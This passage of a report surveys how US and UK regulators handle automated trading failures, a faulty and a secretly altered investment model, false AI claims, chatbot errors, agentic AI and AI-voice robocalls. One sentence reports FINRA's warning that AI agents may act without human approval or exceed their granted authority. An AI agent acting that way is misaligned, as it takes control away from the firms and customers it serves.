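Securities regulators set duties for trading firms and investment advisers, and bring cases when a system fails or a firm misleads its clients. Firms do not need a regulator's approval for each model they use. Most of the famous cases concern rule-based code, but the same duties apply to firms that use ML.

### Missing controls on orders

A faulty trading system can send thousands of orders before anyone notices. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, brokers must check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply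 with the rule. The checks depend only on the order, so they work the same way whether a person, a fixed program or a learned model produced it.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

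In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for an old function called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg without the counter that tracked filled orders, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

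Knight checked orders entering its systems, but it did not compare the orders leaving its router, the program that sent them to exchanges, with the orders that had come in. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

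The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight's system was ordinary code that did not use machine learning. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

Citigroup's London trading business had more controls but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, but typed the amount into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was evidently worth about $7,650, so the basket came to $444 billion.

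Citigroup's order-entry system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. Most were soft blocks, which the system allowed the trader to override without scrolling down, and the trader did so. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket, and further checks stopped about $7 billion more. An algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces to be spread over the day, though other controls suspended many of these orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest about 15 minutes after entering the order. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

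UK rules require trading firms to set suitable limits and prevent mistaken orders. Citigroup's main missing control in London was a hard block on the total value of a basket of stocks, which its New York desk had used since 2013. London had a hard limit for each stock in a basket, but it was set at $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Live monitoring also failed. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team, covering for colleagues on leave, did not react to 284 other alerts.

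The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The trading software was again ordinary code, and a person made the original mistake.

The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, the firm lost $2.7 million after its systems sent an exchange part of a large purchase without the matching sale. Over the next four years, it fixed most of the problems its own auditors found, but it did not add the missing block in London. As with Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had identified the weakness well before the later loss.

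### Faulty and altered models

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that chose shares with little human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns to build a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) explains that in April 2007 two programmers made an error connecting the two parts. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals, so a risk of 3%, sent as 0.03, would have been read as 0.03%. The optimizer gave too little weight to risks common to many shares, such as industry risks, and clients later complained that their portfolios relied too heavily on certain industries.

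An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the risk model with a new version. It had gone unnoticed for about 26 months. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it yet. The firm meanwhile blamed its poor results on market volatility. It corrected the model between September and November, but the chief executive learned of the error only in November, when an employee told him. The firm told SEC examiners on 31 March 2010, after learning that they were about to inspect it. It told clients two weeks later, having hidden the error from them for almost 10 months.

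The firm repaid clients the $217 million they had lost and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, according to the SEC (2011). The firm also settled a private lawsuit over the error (Insurance Journal, *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*, 2011).

The SEC (2012) said these were its first cases over an error in a quantitative investment model. The agency relied heavily on a former senior executive who understood the model and had argued for telling the chief executive about the error. In return for this help, it took no action against the former executive. The error was in ordinary code, but an outsider would still have struggled to find it because only Rosenberg and a small group of employees had full access to the model.

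The SEC also faulted the firm for lacking procedures to make sure the model worked as clients had been led to expect. Nobody independent had checked the programmers' code before the firm used it. Cadwalader's *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011) objected that the SEC gave advisers little guidance on what procedures would be enough, and questioned what compliance staff could contribute to a complex model. The doubt about compliance staff is fair, but it does not excuse the lack of any independent check. Banks solve this problem by having technical staff who did not build a model validate it.

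The Two Sigma case is closer to machine learning because it involved models that forecast share prices, and quantitative firms generally fit such models to market data. However, the alleged fault was that a person secretly changed the models. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, who developed models at the firm, altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly told Two Sigma that the models made original forecasts when they largely copied those of its other models, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result.

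Copied forecasts are harmful because a firm combines many models partly so that their errors cancel out. If four forecasts have independent errors of similar size, their average has about half the typical error of any one of them. If the other three copy the first, the average is no more accurate than the first alone, and a firm that believes the four are independent will bet too much on it. According to the SEC, the changes cost some of Two Sigma's clients at least $165 million.

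Two Sigma's staff recognised by March 2019 that employees could change models without proper controls, but the firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. It uncovered Wu's changes itself, about 21 months after they began. The SEC (2025) announced in January 2025 that Two Sigma had voluntarily repaid the $165 million and would pay $90 million in penalties. The settlement also covered a breach of whistleblower rules, because the firm had required departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency. Such a requirement could deter insiders like the one who helped the SEC with AXA Rosenberg from coming forward.

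### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases against investment advisers for "AI washing", or making false claims about using AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said it used its clients' data to improve its AI's predictions of which companies would succeed. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC alleged that neither firm had developed the algorithm it promised or used one to give advice (Davis Polk, *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update*, 2024). Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2024).

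In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and its leaders, who had raised almost $4 million by promoting an AI trading platform that did not work as they claimed. Royer Cooper Cohen Braunfeld's *AI Washing and the SEC* reports penalties of $310,000 and charges that also covered false performance figures and personal use of company money.

The SEC has also brought cases against technology companies that raised money from investors. Presto Automation had said that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but staff still had to help with most of them. It paid no penalty when it settled in January 2025, partly because of its poor finances and its cooperation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025). In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. It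 alleged that contract workers overseas made most of the app's "AI" purchases. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* concludes that the SEC is applying old theories of fraud to AI companies without needing new law.

Some of the latest suits are about outright theft. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, describes a case in which fraudsters allegedly posed as advisers from well-known firms in WhatsApp groups, persuaded more than 300 people to join a fake AI trading platform, and took $12.5 million. The platform's trading signals never existed, so there was no model producing them. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), published a day before Romero's report, put losses from fake AI share-trading schemes at more than $15 million.

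David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media.

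### What each kind of case takes to prove

| Fault | What the regulator has to show | Main evidence | Does someone have to study the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing controls | The firm lacked a check that the rules required | Order records, alert logs, written procedures | No, only the systems around it |
| Faulty or altered model | The firm hid or neglected a fault, or someone changed the model secretly | Code, test results, internal messages, insiders | Usually |
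| False claims about AI | The firm made an untrue statement that would matter to investors | Advertisements, filings, evidence of what the firm really used | Rarely |

False claims are usually the easiest to prove because the regulator can compare an advertisement with what the firm did, and if the model does not exist, there is no model to examine. Delphia made its case especially simple by admitting to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not built the algorithm, and then continuing to advertise it. The SEC also did not have to show that Delphia or Global Predictions meant to deceive anyone, because US law on investment advisers also covers careless false statements. A case against a firm that has a real model but exaggerates its accuracy would be harder to prove, since someone would have to test the model.

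Cases over missing controls require more technical work, but the rule specifies what investigators should look for. Cases over faulty models are the hardest. Two specialists from the SEC's Quantitative Analytics Unit helped investigate Wu, and the AXA Rosenberg case depended on an insider.

No regulator in these cases punished a firm simply because its model made bad predictions. Losing clients' money with a poor model is not in itself an offence, provided the firm was honest and took reasonable care. The accuracy of ML models can decline through drift, and under the approach taken so far, a regulator would have to show that the firm noticed the decline and hid it, or lacked reasonable means of detecting it.

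The number of AI cases is a poor guide to how much harm AI does in the markets, because an agency with limited resources has a reason to choose cases it can prove quickly. The SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), although the agency's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases.

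### The SEC's withdrawn rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to address a problem that none of these cases covered. Suppose a broker earns money on every trade, and its app uses a learned model to decide which messages each customer sees. If the developers train the model to increase revenue, it may select messages that make inexperienced customers trade more often, even if those customers lose money as a result. The broker has made no false claim, and its order controls work properly. Its developers may not know which messages have this effect.

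The proposal covered any technology that predicted, guided or optimised for investors' behaviour, when a broker or adviser used it in dealing with them. The firm would have to identify each use in which the technology took the firm's own interests into account, then decide whether this put those interests ahead of the investors'. If so, the firm would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure alone would not be enough. In the example, the broker could remove revenue from the model's training target and check that the new version no longer encouraged excessive trading.

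Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, and most of the industry opposed it. Critics said the definition was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet or a simple retirement calculator, and that firms would have to document many harmless tools. They also objected that the proposal abandoned disclosure, the usual remedy in US securities law, and warned that firms might stop offering useful technology to avoid the cost. Others considered the rule unnecessary because advisers already owe their clients a duty of loyalty and brokers must act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment.

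The objection that the rule was too broad was strong, and a narrower definition would have addressed much of it. The argument that existing duties were enough is weaker, because the best-interest duty for brokers applies only when they make a recommendation, and a flashing price alert or a list of popular shares may not count as one.

The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others from the same period on 12 June 2025, and said it did not intend to issue final versions. Any future rule would have to start with a new proposal. Regulators can still act if an app's prompts amount to recommendations or mislead customers, but they would have to prove this in each case.

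### FINRA's position on generative AI

FINRA has relied on its existing rules. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024, it created no new duties but reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools bought from another company.

The most important of these rules requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to make its staff and business comply with the law. If a broker uses a language model to review employees' emails for signs of misconduct, its procedures should cover the model's accuracy and reliability and the privacy of the data. If a chatbot answers customers' questions, the broker is responsible for the answers, which must meet the same standards of fairness and balance as those from its human staff.

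FINRA gave more detail in its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025. It found that brokers used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information from them. It suggested that brokers test the tools before use, keep records of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model produced each answer and have people check the results. FINRA also warned that AI agents could act without human approval or exceed the authority a broker meant to give them, and that the steps they took could be hard to reconstruct.

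These suggestions resemble model risk management in banks, although FINRA makes no exception for generative AI. Its approach leaves no gap while new rules are written, but "reasonably designed" gives a broker little idea of how many chatbot conversations it must review or what error rate is acceptable. Orders placed by an AI agent must still pass the automatic checks that Knight lacked. No comparable rule requires an automatic check on what a chatbot tells a customer, so supervision of those conversations depends on each broker's own procedures.

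## How the UK's Financial Conduct Authority supervises AI without AI rules

Like FINRA, the FCA relies on general rules that apply to AI without mentioning it. It says it plans no extra regulations for AI, because it thinks flexible rules suit a fast-moving technology and support growth. An official argued in the FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that legislation "will never keep up".

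In late 2024, a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, and most deployments were of low importance.

### The two main duties

The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms must consider whether their products suit the buyers, whether prices are fair, whether customers understand what they are told, and whether customers can get help. They must collect evidence on these questions, check whether some groups of customers do worse than others, and report to their boards at least once a year.

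The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for these duties whether they build an AI system or buy it from a supplier, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* lists other existing rules that apply, including those on risk controls, outsourcing and complaints.

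### A worked example: a chatbot that gives wrong answers

Suppose a bank uses an outside developer's general-purpose model in a chatbot for customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The chatbot sometimes tells customers they cannot ask for lower payments when they can. Some of them then borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

The chatbot has 40,000 of these conversations a month, but the bank receives only 30 complaints about it, because most customers who get a wrong answer do not realise it. The bank therefore has staff check a random sample of 400 conversations against its lending policy. The table separates customers the bank has recorded as vulnerable from the rest, meaning those whose health or circumstances put them at greater risk of harm.

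| Customers | Conversations checked | Wrong answers | Error rate | Estimated wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as vulnerable | 60 | 9 | 15% | 900 |
| Others | 340 | 15 | 4.4% | 1,500 |
| Total | 400 | 24 | 6% | 2,400 |

Because so few conversations were checked, the true error rate for vulnerable customers could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. For other customers, the range is about 3% to 7%. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

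The FCA expects this kind of checking but does not prescribe a method. In September 2025 it surveyed 38 firms about how well customers understood their communications. Financial Institutions News' *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* reports that good practice included using several sources to find out where customers struggle, and testing communications before and after launch. The FCA has also praised an AI tool that searches recorded calls for signs that a customer is vulnerable, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*.

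Once the bank has these results, it should fix the chatbot or send such questions to staff, then find and compensate customers who lost money. No FCA rule sets an acceptable error rate. The bank could argue that its staff make mistakes in 8% of similar conversations, but a lower average error rate for the chatbot would probably not excuse a much higher rate for vulnerable customers.

The FCA would ask what the senior manager in charge of customer service did. A manager who saw these results and left the chatbot running would find it hard to claim to have taken reasonable steps, as would one who had never asked for any results.

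The FCA can require the bank to hand over transcripts, test results and board reports. It can also make the bank pay for an independent expert's review, restrict its use of the chatbot, order compensation or impose a fine. It generally cannot order the developer to repair the model. Customers can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can order compensation. Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update* notes that the FCA cited this complaints process in 2024 when it explained how its rules apply to AI.

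The bank does not need the FCA's permission to launch the chatbot. The FCA has about one employee for every nine firms, so it depends heavily on firms to look for faults and report them honestly.

### Testing with the regulator

The FCA set up its AI Lab in 2024 to help firms try out AI and to learn from them. The lab's Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA runs with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system with customers or in markets. These firms work with FCA staff to check whether the system is ready, and remain responsible for it throughout.

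The FCA planned two groups of about 5 to 10 firms for AI Live Testing. Work with the first group began in October 2025 and involved Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. For a system like the chatbot above, a firm and the FCA could discuss which errors matter most, how to measure them, and when a person should take over. The FCA can then see where its general rules are hard to apply, before a fault has harmed many people.

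The FCA has promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months of testing. It has already used lessons from AI Live Testing and the sandbox in *AI in financial services* (2026), its paper on good and poor practice.

The schemes seem to have encouraged firms to use AI. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks were ahead of European rivals in trialling AI agents for customers, partly because of the FCA's approach. This lead does not show that the agents are safer. At most about 20 of the roughly 42,000 firms the FCA oversees would take part in the first two groups, and firms that volunteer to work with their regulator are probably more careful than most.

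The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, uses a similar method. It launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024 and chose five products for a pilot. Lenus Health's software predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse, and it raised the question of how to explain predictions to doctors. Newton's Tree worked on detecting drift after a hospital installs an AI product. Philips brought software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and AutoMedica a language model that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines.

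The MHRA published reports on the pilot in 2025, and a second phase with seven products followed. The reports are mainly about how to test such products. For example, someone testing generated text has to decide what counts as an invented statement when several answers might be acceptable. The reports do not show that patients benefited, and taking part in the Airlock does not authorise a product for sale.

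The MHRA can apply what it learns more directly than the FCA can, because most makers of higher-risk devices must still satisfy a certifier before sale. A good test from the Airlock could become part of the evidence every maker has to supply. The FCA has no such check for AI systems, so what it learns reaches other firms mainly through guidance and supervision.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

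The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, began an inquiry into AI in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In its report of 20 January 2026, it accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of exposing the public to serious harm by waiting to see what happened.

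SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists the MPs' concerns, including unexplained decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, more fraud, and unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT.

The committee asked the FCA to issue practical guidance by the end of 2026 on what the consumer protection rules require of firms when they use AI, and how much senior managers need to know about the systems they are responsible for. The committee also called for AI stress tests, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). In such a test, regulators might ask firms what would happen if many automated trading systems sold the same assets at once.

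The FCA has argued that its existing rules are flexible enough to cover AI. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* gives the example of the Consumer Duty, which could lead firms to tell customers when they use AI and to check that the AI does not discriminate against vulnerable people. After the committee's report, the FCA promised further guidance but still opposed AI-specific rules.

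The criticism that the FCA was waiting to see was partly unfair, since its rules already applied to AI and it was testing systems with firms. But the committee was right that many firms did not know how to follow those rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that firms liked having no AI rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations.

### The Mills Review

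The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, drew on 140 written submissions, consumer focus groups and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

Mills expects four shifts. Firms will use AI in almost every function, with people increasingly supervising its work instead of doing it themselves. Consumers will let AI agents compare products and eventually move money for them. Companies that control these agents could gain power over banks and insurers by deciding which products customers see. AI will make fraud and cyberattacks faster and more convincing, but it will improve the defences against them too.

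Mills concludes that the regulatory framework is sound but will be harder to apply as AI acts more independently. The table summarises his assessment at five levels of autonomy. Operational resilience means a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails.

| Rules | AI is a tool | AI and a person work together | AI recommends | AI acts with approval | AI acts within set limits |
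|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work well | Work well | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Work well | Work well | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Work well | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Firms may be able to avoid them |
| Regulatory perimeter | Work well | Harder to apply | Pressure begins | Under pressure | May no longer fit |
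| Operational resilience | Harder to apply | Harder to apply | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Failures may spread across the system |

The Consumer Duty becomes harder to apply when a customer gives permission once and an agent then makes thousands of small decisions, because it is difficult to show that the customer understood them all. Operational resilience is a problem even at the lowest level of autonomy because many firms depend on the same few model and cloud companies. Each firm can plan for a supplier's failure but can't see how many other firms would fail at the same time.

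These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested them against outcomes. Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty, and the firms that responded had reason to prefer rules they already knew, so their agreement that the framework is sound is weaker evidence than it might appear. The finding that the perimeter is under pressure is more persuasive because it goes against the FCA's preference for leaving the framework largely unchanged.

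Mills makes seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review the perimeter, including how people use general-purpose assistants for financial decisions.
2. Coordinate better with other authorities, including on a plan for AI failures that affect many firms.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI and explain what existing duties require, such as the "reasonable steps" expected of senior managers.
4. Expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models itself instead of relying only on what firms and developers report.
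5. Help set standards for AI agents, covering their identity, their authority to act and who pays when they make a mistake.
6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people still deciding when to intervene.
7. Develop a trustworthy public AI service to help people manage their money.

Under its present approach, the FCA would see mostly the bank's own evidence in the chatbot example. The fourth recommendation would address this weakness, but Mills does not want the lab to certify models, so firms would still not need approval to use them.

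### General-purpose assistants and financial advice

In the UK, a firm needs FCA authorisation to carry out certain activities as a business, whatever technology it uses. One of these is regulated financial advice, which involves recommending a product to someone based on their circumstances. Giving general information about pensions or savings usually doesn't require authorisation.

A conversation with an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can move from general information to personal advice. Someone might ask how pensions work, then describe their age, income and savings, and finally ask which fund to choose. If an authorised adviser recommended the fund, the customer could complain to the Ombudsman about bad advice. Many people do not know that they might be unable to do this if a general-purpose assistant made the same recommendation.

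The survey for the Mills Review suggests that the problem could grow. About 26% of people said they trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice, while only 9% of consumers use traditional advisers. According to the FCA, about a fifth, equivalent to 11 million adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set. Actual use could be higher or lower than these answers suggest.

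Authorised firms also complain of unfair competition from AI assistants outside the regulatory perimeter. Under new rules on "targeted support", the firms can make recommendations to groups of customers with similar characteristics, but a recommendation tailored to one person counts as full advice. An assistant outside the perimeter may give a much more personal answer without meeting the rules for either targeted support or full advice.

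Mills recommended that the FCA complete its perimeter review within three to six months, that is, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The FCA could then change its guidance, leave the perimeter as it is, or ask the government to move it. Mills also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers over activities outside the current perimeter. The FCA does not appear to have announced a decision on general-purpose assistants by early December.

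On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that starts payments, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions may need authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an app that only presents information at launch could need authorisation later if its maker adds other functions.

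An assistant that only talks is a harder case. The FCA says financial advice may need authorisation, and it expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice. But it acknowledges that the law is complex when a language model draws on personal context, and it has not said exactly when a conversation becomes advice. Disclaimers are a weak substitute for deciding this, because a person who acts on a bad recommendation loses the same amount of money whether or not it came with a disclaimer.

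Authorised firms also have to prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them. According to Albu, the FCA expects a bank to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. The FCA has separately told consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits set in advance. It plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers to work on these questions.

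### The good practice paper and enforcement

The FCA published its promised paper on good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, before the Treasury Committee's deadline. The paper covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also uses it to warn firms against depending too much on their AI suppliers. The FCA updated the paper on 1 December.

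The paper gives firms examples without creating new rules. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray predicted before publication that the examples would influence supervisors' questions and become an important reference for firms' boards and lawyers. US banks treated the 2011 guidance on model risk in much the same way. The FCA's approach has the advantage of covering generative AI, unlike the US banking guidance of 2026. Its main disadvantage is that firms can study all the examples without learning how many wrong answers from a chatbot are too many.

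No published FCA enforcement case appears to have penalised a firm for how it used an ML system. The Citigroup fine concerned ordinary trading software and a trader's mistake. The lack of cases does not show that firms have avoided harming customers, because supervisors settle many problems privately and the FCA rarely names firms it is investigating. The FCA also took about two years to fine Citigroup after the mistaken trades, so if it began investigating a faulty chatbot today, the public might not hear about the case until late 2028.

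## The FCC and artificial voices in telephone calls

The FCC can act much faster than the FCA did against Citigroup. In early 2024, it took 16 days to trace a batch of calls with an AI-generated voice and order a telephone company to stop carrying them. It later imposed a $6 million fine but does not appear to have collected it. Courts have since made clear that an FCC fine can achieve little by itself.

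### The New Hampshire calls

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered the phone and heard a voice like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who voted in the primary could still vote in November.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. For $150, a magician in New Orleans turned the script into speech with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages. He told the company to display the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was leading a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot.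 Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls in about an hour.

Although the calls showed a false number, they could be traced because each telephone company knows which company handed it a call. Kramer had told the magician that the false number made tracing impossible. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces illegal calls under a federal law, traced the calls back from company to company. By 31 January it had identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for a number of them. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer.

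On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other US voice carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act effectively within 48 hours. The FCC did not need a court to make this threat, which was serious because a telephone company that cannot connect calls to other networks has little left to sell.

### An old law that already fitted

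The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that "artificial" includes voices generated by AI. Telemarketers who use such a voice need the recipient's written consent in advance, unless an exemption applies. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), they need this consent even if a live agent controls the voice during the call.

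The FCC's ruling only applied existing limits to AI voices in robocalls, as JD Supra pointed out, although the agency announced that it had made such voices illegal. A pharmacy can still use an AI voice to call customers who have agreed to it. The ruling was not strictly necessary for the New Hampshire calls, because Kramer used a recording and the Act already covered prerecorded voices. It matters more for systems that generate speech during a conversation, since their users could otherwise argue that nothing was prerecorded.

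The FCC could rule quickly because it was interpreting words already in the statute and had been asking the public about AI and robocalls since November 2023. The FCC (2024) noted that state attorneys general can also use the ruling in their cases against callers.

### How caller authentication works

US carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to check whether a caller has the right to display a number. A call goes through these steps:

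1. The caller's telephone company receives the call and the number the caller wants to display.
2. The company chooses one of three levels, called attestations, to show how far it can vouch for the caller's right to use that number.
3. It creates a short digital record of both numbers, the time and the attestation level. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and sends it with the call.
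4. The recipient's telephone company uses a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it.
5. That company considers the result along with other evidence, such as unusual calling patterns, and decides whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

| Attestation | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
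| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer has the right to use the number |
| C (gateway) | It only knows where the call entered its network |

The signature proves which company vouched for a call, but that company may be wrong. Lingo told the FCC that it had carried 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls, and it signed them all at level A, the highest level, according to CyberScoop. The displayed number belonged to someone with no connection to the calls, so Lingo had no basis for signing them at that level. The FCC concluded that the false attestations made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

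In May 2024 the FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million for 2,000 of the calls. Lingo said it had complied with all federal rules and industry standards and had no part in producing the message (Fortune, 2024). One FCC commissioner noted that Lingo had used STIR/SHAKEN but allegedly chosen the wrong attestation level, and warned against creating new duties through an enforcement case. That concern was fair, but a carrier that gives full attestation without knowing who holds the number defeats the purpose of the system.

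Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million. It also agreed to check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records, and to use level A only for numbers it had supplied itself, according to Mintz (2024). These terms may do more good than the payment because they apply to every later customer.

STIR/SHAKEN does not examine the voice on a call. If Kramer had displayed his own number, Lingo could have given the same fake message a valid level A attestation. The system also works only on internet-based networks, and a call can lose its signature when it crosses older equipment.

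### The fine on Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer for the false number, not for the cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids knowingly displaying misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC used the fake message as evidence of that intent, although the offence does not depend on what a caller says.

To calculate the fine, FCC staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had displayed the false number. The FCC started with $1,000 per call, its usual amount for large spoofing cases, and doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. At $2,000 per call, the fine for the 3,000 calls was $6 million. At the legal maximum of $14,067 per call, it would have been about $42 million.

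Investigators relied on emails, call records, payment records and a recorded interview in which Kramer admitted choosing the number deliberately. As with false claims about AI in the securities markets, the regulator could prove its case from evidence of a person's conduct, without examining ElevenLabs' model or measuring how closely the voice resembled Biden's.

### Who has to collect the money

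Kramer never formally answered the charges, and by December 2025 he had refused to pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The FCC cannot seize the money itself, but it can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue. For Kramer, that period ends in September 2029, and the department does not appear to have sued so far.

The Supreme Court explained the legal status of these fines on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them their constitutional right to a jury trial.

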